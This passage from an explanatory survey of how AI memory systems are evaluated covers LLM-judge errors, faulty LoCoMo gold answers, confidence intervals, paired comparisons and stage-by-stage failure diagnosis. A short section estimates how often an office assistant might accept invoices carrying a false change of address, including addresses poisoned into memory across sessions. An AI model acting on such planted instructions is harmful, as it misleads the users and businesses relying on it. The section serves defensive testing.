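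Some judges compare the answer with the retrieved text instead of the gold answer, a measure Cherif calls faithfulness. A faithful answer can still be wrong, as when an agent retrieves only the March email and replies "48 Mill Lane" in July, after that address has become outdated. In Cherif's experiment, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both wrote and judged the answers, which is best avoided because a model may well miss its own mistakes.

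Even with a gold answer to compare against, judges make some recognisable errors.

A judge may pass an answer that is too vague to use. Asked where to send the contract, an agent might reply "to the client's new premises". This is on topic and doesn't contradict the gold answer, but it wouldn't get the contract delivered. Yu and colleagues found a related problem, in which the judge passed an answer that named the right person or thing but got the time wrong.

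**Partial credit.** One LoCoMo question in their study needed two items, a mansion and a Ferrari, and the system found only the Ferrari. A yes-or-no judge has to mark that answer either right or wrong. A graded scale can record that it is partly right, but people and models seem to agree less on graded scores. When Yu and colleagues had another judge score 100 condensed memories on a scale of 0 to 2, it gave the same score as human experts 91% of the time for accuracy to the source and 85% for usefulness. The task was different and the judge was weaker, so the comparison with yes-or-no marking is only suggestive. The Memora benchmark gives partial marks without a scale by splitting the gold answer into items and marking each one yes or no.

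**Relative dates.** "The Monday after the 9 June email" is correct, but the judge has to work out that this Monday is 15 June. If the answer is just "the following Monday", the judge also needs the date of the email, which it usually doesn't have because it sees only the question and the two answers. The tester can add the email's date to the judge's prompt or require the agent to give full dates.

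**Abstentions.** *EvalMem* counts an answer to an unanswerable question as correct only if it refuses explicitly or clearly acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient. A reply can acknowledge this and still guess, as in "I can't find a reason the client left Mill Lane, but its lease probably ran out." A tester might reasonably mark this wrong, since a reader is likely to remember the guess, but they need to decide beforehand and tell the judge. On questions that do have answers, Yu and colleagues saw their judge reject correct answers because the agent had added a caution such as "no exact date is given".

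### How often judges agree with people

Two of these projects had people check the judge's verdicts.

| Study | Benchmark | Judge | Answers checked | People saw the verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | LongMemEval | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,300 | Yes | 97.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | LoCoMo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,768 | Yes | 92.2% |
| *EvalMem* | Both, plus DynaMem-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 120 | No | 96.7% |

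The *EvalMem* check is the smallest but has the best design. The team drew the 120 answers at random and hid the system, the benchmark and the judge's verdict from the annotators. After a practice round of 30 that didn't count, two people marked each answer and a third settled disagreements. The annotators disagreed with the judge on four answers, which included hedged guesses at unanswerable questions, correct dates in an unfamiliar form, and long answers that mixed the correct value with outdated details. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that two markers would reach by chance, was 0.91 out of a possible 1. With only 120 answers, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 92% and 99%.

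Yu and colleagues had three experts check every verdict in their main experiment. The experts could see each verdict, so they may have accepted it in doubtful cases, which would raise the agreement. The material is also less varied than the large totals suggest. The 1,300 LongMemEval answers are 13 systems' replies to the same 100 questions, so one badly worded gold answer can cause the same error many times.

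Their results show which way the judge errs. On LongMemEval, it rejected 18 right answers and accepted 16 wrong ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out. On LoCoMo, it rejected 293 right answers, such as "3" where the gold answer had "3 weddings", and accepted only one wrong answer. Their corrected scores imply that the 293 were about 12% of all the right answers on LoCoMo, and that there were nearly 1,300 wrong answers.

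The judge's harshness also distorted comparisons, because it was harsher on some systems than on others. The same figures imply that it rejected about 20% of Mem0's right answers but only 6% of those from another system, NanoMemory, even though it wasn't told which system it was marking. Differences in how the systems phrase their answers could explain this. The uneven marking changed some rankings. The judge put NanoMemory slightly ahead of a plain search for the 20 best-matching messages, by 68% to 67%, but after the experts' corrections NanoMemory was behind, by 72% to 74%.

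Running a second judge is a cheaper but weaker check. *EvalMem* used GPT-4o to re-mark the seven systems' LoCoMo answers, and the average score moved by no more than 0.6 points and no ranking changed. The choice between those two judges therefore mattered little, but this check can't rule out mistakes that both make.

### The Penfield Labs audit

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) examined both the answer key and the judge. It found errors in the gold answers to 99 (6.4%) of the 1,540 questions that most papers use. One gold answer names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the car is called only "this beauty" in the conversation and "a red sports car" in the picture's caption. The car's model appears only in a search phrase that someone used to find the picture, and no memory system sees that phrase. Another answer gives a Sunday where the conversation has "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the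 question attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

Penfield Labs published its full list of errors and its scripts so that others can check them. Yu and colleagues found a similar error rate while checking their judge. They compared suspicious gold answers with the complete conversations and found that 19 of 314 questions (6.1%) had faulty gold answers. The faults were of the same kinds: wrong people, wrong dates and claims about time that the text doesn't support. Their questions came from two of the ten dialogues that Penfield Labs audited, so the two counts overlap, but since both teams arrived at about 6%, neither count is likely to be far off.

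Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, also cite an estimate of 6.4%, and say they had noticed many of the errors before reading it. They work for a company that makes a memory system and propose their own benchmark as a replacement, so they benefit if LoCoMo looks bad. Their more interesting complaint is that some gold answers are guesses. For the question "What might John's financial status be?" the key gives "Middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence is John's remark that his children have so much when others don't. An agent that says it can't tell from the conversation will lose the mark, though many people would consider that the better answer. Neither count of errors necessarily includes cases like this.

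To test the judge, Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini mark them with the prompts and settings of published evaluations. GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.8% of these wrong answers. It rejected about 89% of those with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. The answers it accepted were mostly vague ones that identified the right topic but left out every detail. A memory system with poor search could easily produce such answers, because it may find the right conversation and miss the fact.

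### How both results can be true

GPT-4o-mini accepted 63% of wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people 97% of the time. These figures are compatible because they describe different judges, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much newer and larger. On LoCoMo, it was too strict rather than too lenient. The prompts may also have differed.

The figures would be compatible even for a single judge, because they come from different mixes of answers. Agreement is averaged over all the answers the tested systems wrote, and most of those are easy to mark. If 30 of 1,000 answers are vague and wrong, a judge that accepts 19 of those 30 and makes no other mistake agrees with people on 981 answers, or 98.1%. If a new system answers 400 of 1,000 questions vaguely and wrongly, the same judge will accept about 250 of those answers, making the system's score about 25 points too high. A high rate of agreement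 therefore holds only for the mix of answers in the sample, and a new system may produce a different mix.

Penfield Labs overstates the problem when it concludes that score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted. The 63% is the acceptance rate for deliberately vague answers, not the smallest meaningful difference between two systems. If both systems give vague answers equally rarely, the fault will hardly affect the comparison. The tester needs to read some of each system's answers to find out how often they are vague.

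Faulty gold answers have a similar effect. If six per cent of the questions are bad, every system's score will fall, but the ranking stays the same if all the scores fall equally. However, an agent that keeps careful track of who said what will contradict the key on the 24 questions Penfield Labs identified as misattributed, while a careless agent may match it. That alone could give the careless agent a lead of up to about 1.6 points on LoCoMo.

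### Validating a judge

A tester can combine the strengths of these checks with little work. A day or two of marking should be enough for a test like the address example.

1. Write the marking rules first. They should cover incomplete lists, outdated extras, relative dates and hedged guesses, and the judge and the human markers should get the same rules.
2. Draw a random sample of real answers from every system under test, and hide the system's name and the judge's verdict. Have two people mark each answer separately and a third settle the differences. Let them check the gold answer against the history as they go, and record faulty gold answers separately from the judge's errors.
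3. Sample the abstention questions separately. They make up only 6% of LongMemEval-S, so a random sample of 120 answers would contain about seven, too few to show whether the judge handles them properly.
4. Add controls whose correct marks are already known. Known-right answers can reword the gold answer, for example "number 5, on Quay Street". Known-wrong ones should include a near miss ("15 Quay Street"), an outdated value ("48 Mill Lane") and a vague reply ("the client's new premises"). Use plenty of each kind, because even a judge that rejects all of 50 vague answers could still be accepting up to about 6% of them.
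5. Report two error rates for each system, the share of right answers that the judge rejected and the share of wrong answers that it accepted. A single agreement figure hides the difference. If the judge fails, change the prompt or the model and repeat the check on fresh answers, since a prompt adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than it is.
6. Report accuracy on abstention questions separately from accuracy on the rest. On LoCoMo's full set of 1,986 questions, an agent that gets 80% of the answerable questions and 10% of the unanswerable ones right scores 64% overall. So does an agent that gets 65% and 62%. The first agent knows more addresses, but when it doesn't know one it will make one up nine times out of ten.

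## Sample size, repeated runs and comparisons between systems

A score of 90% on a hundred questions depends partly on which questions the tester asked. Another hundred about the same client could easily have given 86% or 93%, even with a perfect answer key and judge. Before comparing two scores, a tester needs to know how much each could vary by chance.

### The interval around one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the tester could have asked. The score then estimates how the agent would do on the whole set, and the standard error (SE) measures how far such estimates typically stray. If p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions:

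SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

For 90 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. For 450 out of 500, it runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. Five times as many questions make the interval only about 2.2 times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

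Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a test is small. For scores near 100%, the interval can also extend past 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval is a common alternative that stays within the possible range.

| Right answers | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 450 of 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |
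| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 26 of 30 | 74.5% to 98.8% | 70.3% to 94.7% |

The last row matters because LongMemEval-S has only 30 abstention questions. A system that gets 26 of them right may be no better at abstaining than one that gets 23 right.

### Questions from the same dialogue

The simple formula gives a score of 90% on LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions a margin of 1.5 points either way, which is probably too narrow because the questions come from just ten dialogues, about 154 from each. If a memory system garbles the dates in one dialogue, it will probably miss many of the questions about it, so those 154 results carry less information than 154 unrelated ones would.

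The design effect measures the loss. With m questions per dialogue and a correlation of ρ between the results of two questions from the same dialogue, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. The correlations in this table are assumed, to show how much depends on them:

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin at a score of 90% |
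|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,540 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.01 | 2.53 | 609 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.05 | 8.65 | 178 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.10 | 16.3 | 94 | ±6.0 points |

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports a gap of 17 points between its system's best and worst LoCoMo conversations. If all ten conversations were equally hard, chance would typically produce a gap of up to about 11 points. The larger gap suggests a correlation of roughly 0.01 within conversations, although ten scores are too few to estimate it precisely.

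*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) is weak evidence against clustering. It reports resampling whole dialogues and gives an interval of 59.8% to 62.3% for GPT-5.4 on LoCoMo. That is narrower than 1,986 independent right-or-wrong questions would give, so the paper probably used partial marks or resampled something smaller than the ten dialogues. On three other kinds of test, Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

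Writing more questions about the same dialogues barely increases the effective sample size. If answers about the same dialogue have a correlation of 0.05, doubling LoCoMo's questions would raise the equivalent number of independent questions from 178 to 188, while spreading the original 1,540 over twenty dialogues would raise it to 321. LongMemEval-S largely avoids this problem because each question has its own history. The problem does affect Spencer's nine-week comparison, since the 324 answers in each cell come from six simulated users.

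### Running the same test again

An agent can also give different answers to the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small early differences led to different solutions. An assistant that searches once and answers has fewer chances to diverge than one that searches repeatedly, so the figures may apply more to agentic retrieval than to simple recall.

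A tester can repeat a memory test by judging the same answers again, asking the questions again with the same memory store, or rebuilding the store from the history. Only a rebuild shows how much the writing step varies, but it is also more expensive. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, loading the ten conversations took several hours of paid model use, so the experiments that removed one component at a time reused saved stores. If a saved store happens to be good, every repeat that uses it will benefit.

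Each additional run of the same questions reduces the variance of the score by less than the one before. In Miller's example, where answers are marked right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two runs cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After about four runs, money is usually better spent on new questions about new histories.

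### The audit of LongMemEval-S

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, measured several kinds of variation in one system, the retrieval part of the memory product Archivist. For each of the 500 LongMemEval-S questions, fixed code selects up to 16 sessions from the history. For about half of the questions, it also adds an index of dates and possible answers. An answer model reads this material and replies, and GPT-4o judges the reply. Because the code produces the same material every time, Chanhnourack could repeat or replace a later step without changing the earlier ones.

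With Claude Opus 5 as the answer model, the system got 479 questions right in the first pass and 475 in the second. Eight verdicts changed, six from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. When GPT-4o judged the same answers from the first pass again, three verdicts changed and the total became 478.

A rival system, Chronos, has a published score of 478, so Archivist is one question ahead, three behind or level, depending on which of its results is used. A second judge, GLM-5.3, gave both passes 472. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in cases about safety and political ideology.

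The answer model made a much bigger difference. From the same retrieved material, seven models scored as follows:

| Answer model | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (first pass) | 479 |
| Grok 4.6 (first pass) | 476 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (30 billion parameters) | 93 |

This isn't a fair ranking of the models, because some configurations had tools available and each call to Claude Opus 5 also carried about 60,000 characters of the author's instructions and notes. Still, a tester who knew only one of Archivist's scores, 93 or 479, would know very little about Archivist.

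Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, draw the opposite conclusion about their own system. Eight answer models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval, which they take as a sign that the memory, rather than the model, determines answer quality. But all eight models were capable, and the paper's LoCoMo scores range from 81.1% with GPT-5.4-mini to 93.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. It seems more likely that the answer model stops mattering much once it is good enough for the test.

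### Twenty-three gains and three losses

In another experiment, Chanhnourack kept the same answer model (GPT-6.1 Sol) and changed what it read. In the baseline, the model received at most ten sessions per question. In the full package, it received up to 16, along with the index and some instructions. The model answered 454 questions correctly with the baseline and 474 with the full package.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
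|---|---|---|
| **Package right** | 451 | 23 |
| **Package wrong** | 3 | 23 |

Only 26 questions separate the two, the 23 that the package gained and the 3 that it lost. If the package made no difference, each of the 26 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 23 to 3 is

2 × (1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600) ÷ 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00009

The terms in the bracket are the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 losses out of 26. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, and its result makes luck a very poor explanation of the gain.

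The gain is (23 − 3) ÷ 500, or 4.0 points. Its standard error is √(26 − 20² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.010, which gives an interval of 2.0 to 6.0 points. Chanhnourack's resampling method gives 2.2 to 6.0. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would have been 0.8 to 7.2. Pairing the results by question makes the comparison more precise because largely the same questions are hard for both versions.

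Of the 23 gains, 18 were among the 34 questions for which the baseline sessions lacked some of the evidence. On the other 466 questions, the package had five gains and three losses. The extra sessions probably caused most of the gains, but Chanhnourack made this split after seeing the results, and the index and instructions changed along with the sessions.

On the full package, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 15 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 10 that Claude Opus 5 missed. By the same test, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 42% of the time, so it is weak evidence that either system is better. The result doesn't show that the two are equal, since the interval for the difference runs from three points in favour of Claude Opus 5 to one point in favour of GPT-6.1 Sol.

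Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *D²ACCI* that adding keyword search to a memory system built at Xiaomi raised its LongMemEval score by 1.0 point and lowered its LoCoMo score by 0.4. A developer looking only at these totals would keep the feature for one benchmark and drop it for the other. But the paired counts were 17 gains to 12 losses on LongMemEval and 27 to 34 on LoCoMo, and either difference could easily be chance.

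On LoCoMo, a paired test also has to account for the questions being grouped into ten dialogues. *MINDSET* (2026) does this when it compares its memory system with others on 700 questions. Its lead over LightMem was 0.026 in token F1, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.064, so LightMem may be just as good. With only ten dialogues, a test that treats each one as a coin toss can't give a two-sided p-value below 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 0.002, however many questions there are.

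A tester can calculate beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. If two systems disagree on 5% of independent questions, about as often as in Chanhnourack's experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference takes about 240 questions. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 970, and a one-point difference about 3,900. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, too few to reliably detect differences of one or two points.

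### Picking a winner and testing it on the same questions

The audit's main weakness is that Chanhnourack developed every component on the same 500 questions and kept no untouched test set, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new questions. Chanhnourack also has a product to sell and withholds the code that selects the sessions, so other people can recount the published answers and verdicts but can't rebuild the system. Each side of the 474 to 454 comparison was run only once, and no human checked the verdicts. These limits hardly affect the finding that GPT-4o gave different verdicts on identical answers, but they matter a great deal to whether the package would gain four points elsewhere.

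An earlier LoCoMo experiment by Chanhnourack gives reason for caution. In the first run, the package raised token F1 by 2.0 points when the program scored the whole reply. When only the final answer line was scored, the change was −0.04 points, with an interval from about −1.2 to 1.2.

Choosing the best of several versions creates a similar bias, because the best score is partly due to luck. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organising an agent on 40 tasks. The best one beat the simplest by 3.75 points, but the two tied on 40 new tasks. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a benefit, but without the second set the team would have reported a gain. A tester who tries several memory settings should therefore set some histories aside and use them only once, to test the winner.

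Testing a repair only on past failures is just as misleading. Chanhnourack added a step in which a model checked each draft answer against the evidence. The check corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers but made 11 of 58 right answers wrong. At that rate, the system would have lost about 90 questions over the full test.

### Published scores that don't compare

Several of the highest published LongMemEval figures measure different things, as Chanhnourack found by tracing them back:

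| System | Published result | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 478 of 500 (95.6%) | A plain count of right answers |
| Mastra | 94.87% | An average over question types; the plain count is 468 (93.6%) |
| OMEGA | 95.4% | An average over question types; the plain count is 466 (93.2%), with GPT-4.1 as judge |
| agentmemory V4 | 481 of 500 (96.2%) | The agent received a file holding only the evidence sessions |

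An average over types gives each of the six types equal weight, however many questions it has. One of the 30 preference questions is then worth 0.56 points, and one of the 133 questions about time is worth 0.13. When every question counts equally, each is worth 0.2. The evidence-only file makes a bigger difference because it holds about two sessions per question instead of 40 to 60, which leaves almost nothing to search through.

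Zhu and Wu claim the best result on LongMemEval, 95.60%, which is 0.73 points above Mastra's 94.87%. Their figure is exactly 478 out of 500, so they seem to have compared their overall accuracy with Mastra's average over question types. Using overall accuracy for both systems widens the gap to two points. Their table leaves out Chronos, which also scored 95.60%. They acknowledge that judges, prompts and the amount of retrieved text differ between the systems they list.

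Papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different questions or different measures. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) uses 1,501 of LoCoMo's answerable questions because it leaves out those that depend on images. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) uses 98 questions in all, and its score of 59.4% has an interval from 49.4% to 68.7%. For LongMemEval-S, *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) reports 88.2% "retrieval-sufficiency accuracy", which measures the retrieved material, not the final answers.

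The best LoCoMo scores are also close to the limit set by the benchmark's faulty gold answers. Liu and colleagues report 93.59%, and Zhu and Wu report 93.60%. A system that answered every question correctly would score about the same if it were marked wrong on every question in Penfield Labs' list of errors.

The safest comparison is for the tester to run both systems with the same questions, answer model and judge. Where that isn't possible, published verdicts for each question would at least allow a paired test. Chanhnourack found no such verdicts for the rival systems tested on the full LongMemEval-S histories.

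### What zero successful attacks rules out

Suppose a tester sends the office assistant 100 invoices, each with a false change of address, and it never accepts the change. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest true rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3 ÷ n. This upper limit is 3.0% for 100 attempts and 1.0% for 300.

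The audit includes an example of how a small test can miss a problem. Before adopting a new setting for Grok 4.6, Chanhnourack tried it on 60 questions that the system usually got right, and the system still answered all of them correctly. The full runs then scored 15 and 9 questions lower than before. The new setting turned about 3.4% of right answers wrong, and at that rate a 60-question test has a 13% chance of finding no errors.

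The chance that an attack succeeds at least once also grows with repeated use. If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each task, and the tasks are independent, that chance reaches 64% over 20 tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰).

| Chance of success per task | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent tasks |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 3.0% (the most that 0 in 100 allows) | 45% |
| 1.0% (the most that 0 in 300 allows) | 18% |

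To bring the last figure below 5% with the same confidence, the tester would need nearly 1,200 attempts without a success. These calculations assume that every task contains an attack. If only one in ten does, a 5% success rate gives a 10% chance of at least one success over 20 tasks.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the assistant either always falls for a certain wording or never does, sending 20 invoices with that wording gives an attacker little more chance than sending one, and the chance of any success stays near 5%. A false address saved to memory also makes later tasks depend on earlier ones, so a tester has to measure that risk over whole sequences of sessions. The 300 attempts may not be independent either. If they consist of ten wordings on 30 invoices each, they give strong evidence about those ten wordings but much less about an eleventh that an attacker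 might try.

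## Finding which stage of memory failed

Suppose a tester has asked enough questions to be confident that the office assistant gets about a third of them wrong. This error rate doesn't show whether the assistant failed to store the facts, find them or use them, and each failure needs a different fix.

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) asked seven memory systems which banking service a simulated user's budget app worked with. The user had said early on that the app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, and many sessions later mentioned that Alex's finance tracker worked with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, six of the seven systems answered "StarlingBank". Three of the six had stored the right information and needed a better search. The other three had not saved it in a usable form, so a better search would not have helped.

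### The oracle ladder

To tell these cases apart, Zhu and colleagues run the same questions under three conditions, each of which replaces more of the system with a perfect component:

1. In the normal run, the agent uses its own store, its own search and its own answer model.
2. With perfect retrieval, the store stays as the agent wrote it. Whatever the model searches for, the search tool returns the stored records that contain the right value or a competing one, such as ZephyrBank and StarlingBank.
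3. With perfect evidence, the model receives the original messages that state those values, so neither the store nor the search matters.

Neither oracle tells the model which value is right, so it still has to work out whose bank is whose. The differences in accuracy then put a size on each stage's errors:

Retrieval error = perfect retrieval − normal run

Writing error = perfect evidence − perfect retrieval

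Use error = 100% − perfect evidence

Suppose the office assistant scores 62%, 74% and 91%.

| Condition | Right answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 62% | |
| Perfect retrieval | 74% | 74 − 62 = 12 to retrieval |
| Perfect evidence | 91% | 91 − 74 = 17 to writing |
| Every answer right | 100% | 100 − 91 = 9 to use |

The three losses add up to 38 points, which is the share of wrong answers in the normal run.

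The bank question shows why the middle condition is worth running. One of the six systems, a plain similarity search over the raw messages, returned both banks but not the message that said whose app worked with StarlingBank. The StarlingBank message began with "It", so it seemed to be about the user's own app. The model answered correctly when given all the relevant messages, so retrieval had failed.

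Mem0's store also contained "ZephyrBank", in a note that the user had asked where the bank was based. But nothing in the store linked the bank to PennyTrack, and the model still answered "StarlingBank" when it received every relevant stored record. It answered correctly only when it received the original messages, so the failure was in the writing stage. A tester who only searched the store for "ZephyrBank" would have found it and blamed the wrong stage.

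Some agents have no search step because they place their whole memory in the prompt. For these, Zhu and colleagues check whether the right value appears anywhere in the memory text. They count a writing error if it is absent and a reading error if it is present. This check is cruder and can misclassify errors. In another of their cases, an agent that kept a notebook recorded the user's favourite cosmetics brand as a "preferred store". When asked about cosmetics, it named a neighbour's brand instead. The check would count this as a reading error because the right name was still in the notebook, but the mistake happened when the agent wrote the note.

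### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction assumes that a better component never makes answers worse, but in practice some answers change from right to wrong. If perfect retrieval corrects 16 of 100 answers and spoils 4, the net gain is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 20. With so few questions, a tester couldn't tell whether retrieval or writing causes more of the assistant's errors. Zhu and colleagues calculate intervals over whole simulated histories. If an interval lies entirely below zero, they report an anomaly instead of an error size.

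The order of the conditions matters too. Perfect retrieval would gain the 12 points with the store as it is, but better writing would gain the 17 points only if the search were already perfect. No condition combines perfect writing with the agent's own search. If that search also missed the newly saved facts, repairing the writing alone would gain much less than 17 points.

A question can also fail for two reasons at once. Suppose the store lacks the Quay Street address and the model would also have misread the June email. The answer is wrong in all three conditions, so the ladder records a use error but not the gap in the store.

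The 9-point loss attributed to use is probably an underestimate, because the model received only relevant messages. In a further condition, Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the text that the model had read in the normal run. After 50 sessions, Mem0's use error was 2% with clean evidence and 20% with the mixture. The plain search over raw messages had a 2% use error in both conditions. Irrelevant text therefore harmed Mem0 but not the plain search, so a tester needs the extra condition to find out whether it harms their own system.

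The oracles can also be wrong. The perfect retriever finds records by matching the text of the right value, so it could miss "No. 5, Quay St" when looking for "5 Quay Street" and make the writing stage look worse than it is. A store of raw messages works as a control because it leaves nothing out. Its writing error should be zero, and a nonzero error points to a fault in the test.

### EvalMem's three examiners

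*EvalMem* diagnoses each wrong answer separately instead of comparing averages as the ladder does. It uses three examiners, all built on GPT-5-mini. The Encoding Examiner looks in the store for the facts the question requires. The Retrieval Examiner checks whether the records the system's own search returns contain those facts, how high they rank, and how much of the returned text they make up. The Generation Examiner gives the answer model only the gold evidence and checks whether it answers correctly.

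A further step combines these findings into 11 defect codes. The table gives the average share of all LoCoMo questions that received each code. The examples are invented.

| Stage | Defect | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The fact is missing from the store | No record of the June move | 3.8% |
| Encoding | The record is ambiguous | "They are moving to the new place" | 1.8% |
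| Encoding | The record is wrong | "15 Quay Street" | 1.3% |
| Encoding | The store holds a made-up fact relevant to an abstention question | "The client left Mill Lane because of the rent" | 0.8% |
| Retrieval | The search misses a stored fact | The June record exists but doesn't come back | 12.0% |
| Retrieval | The evidence ranks below fifth place | The June record comes eighth | 3.8% |
| Retrieval | The evidence is under 20% of the returned text | One line about the move in pages of complaints | 4.4% |
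| Retrieval | The search returns misleading records for an abstention question | The reason for leaving Station Road | 2.0% |
| Generation | The model ignores the evidence | It gives an address from its training | 2.5% |
| Generation | The model reasons wrongly from the evidence | It gives 9 June as the moving date | 2.6% |
| Generation | The model answers when it should abstain | It guesses why the client left Mill Lane | 1.4% |

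*EvalMem* can assign several codes to a wrong answer, but never both an encoding defect and a retrieval failure. If the fact is absent from the store, *EvalMem* records an encoding defect, because no search could have returned the fact. Without this rule, every lost fact would count against both stages and retrieval would look worse than it is.

Under this rule, the diagnosis depends on how well the Encoding Examiner searches. If it overlooks a stored fact, it reports an encoding failure when the fault may have been in retrieval. An ordinary similarity search using only the question found 70.2% of the evidence that was present for LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions. Unlike the agent, the examiner knows the answer, and adding the gold facts to the query raised the figure to 88.7%. The examiner also searches by keyword, name, date and topic, merges the results, has a model re-rank them, and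 repeats the process up to four times. With all these additions, it found 95.6%.

That test used an index of LoCoMo's complete dialogues. The examiner probably misses more facts in a real store, which may hold them in condensed or reworded form. Even if it misses only 4.4% of stored facts, about one of the 3.8 points that *EvalMem* attributes to missing facts could come from stored facts that the examiner failed to find.

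The examiners' judgements seem fairly reliable otherwise. Each examiner's agreement with human markers on 150 questions had a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.86. The method requires access to the store and to the text passed to the answer model, which rules out many closed products. It also uses about 8.5 model calls and 47,000 input tokens per question. The codes apply only to wrong answers, so a tester could avoid most of those calls and tokens by skipping questions answered correctly.

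### What EvalMem found in seven systems

Retrieval was the most common source of defects on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers | Retrieval defects | Encoding defects | Generation defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 31.9% | 22.1% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| LongMemEval-S | 26.6% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 39.2% | 25.9% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

The defects outnumber the wrong answers because some answers have more than one defect. On LoCoMo, retrieval remained the most common source of defects in every system when the team replaced the shared embedding model with each system's own.

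*EvalMem* attributes the most failures to retrieval partly because of how it defines them. Suppose the search returns ten records of equal length, and only one gives the Quay Street address. That record is 10% of the text, below the 20% threshold, so if the model answers wrongly, *EvalMem* attributes the error to retrieval, even though the model received the right address. The team chose its thresholds to match human labels, but raising this one from 10% to 30% increases the frequency of the defect from 1.8% to 8.1% of questions.

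Retrieval failures still outnumber encoding failures on LoCoMo, 12.0% to 7.7%, if only outright misses, where the record isn't found, are counted. But another table in *EvalMem* puts outright misses at 5.0% with the same number of returned records. That table covers only answerable questions, so one would expect its figure to be at least 12.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The evidence that retrieval causes the most failures is therefore stronger if poor ranking and clutter count as retrieval failures than if only outright misses do.

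A better answer model mostly helped generation, the stage that model performs. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut generation defects on LoCoMo by 29%, encoding defects by 19% and retrieval defects by 9%.

To test whether the diagnosis was useful, the team built MemWiki, an extra index for each system's existing memories. A model breaks the stored records into single facts, tags, summaries and questions answerable from them, and links each new entry to its source. The system's own search covers both the old records and the new entries, but the new entries can fill at most 30% of the results.

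MemWiki raised average accuracy by 2.5 points on LoCoMo and 2.3 on LongMemEval-S, and cut retrieval defects by 3.2 points on both. Across the seven systems on LoCoMo, it corrected 572 wrong answers and made 230 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest, at 4.6 points, for GAM, which had one of the highest rates of retrieval defects. TiMem, which had the lowest rate, gained only 0.3 points, which could be chance. This pattern supports the diagnosis, but most of the retrieval defects remained. The experiment also didn't test a repair aimed at another stage, so it can't show that retrieval was the best place to start. MemWiki improves searching by writing new records, so a retrieval defect doesn't always call for a change to the search itself.

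### Answering with and without memory

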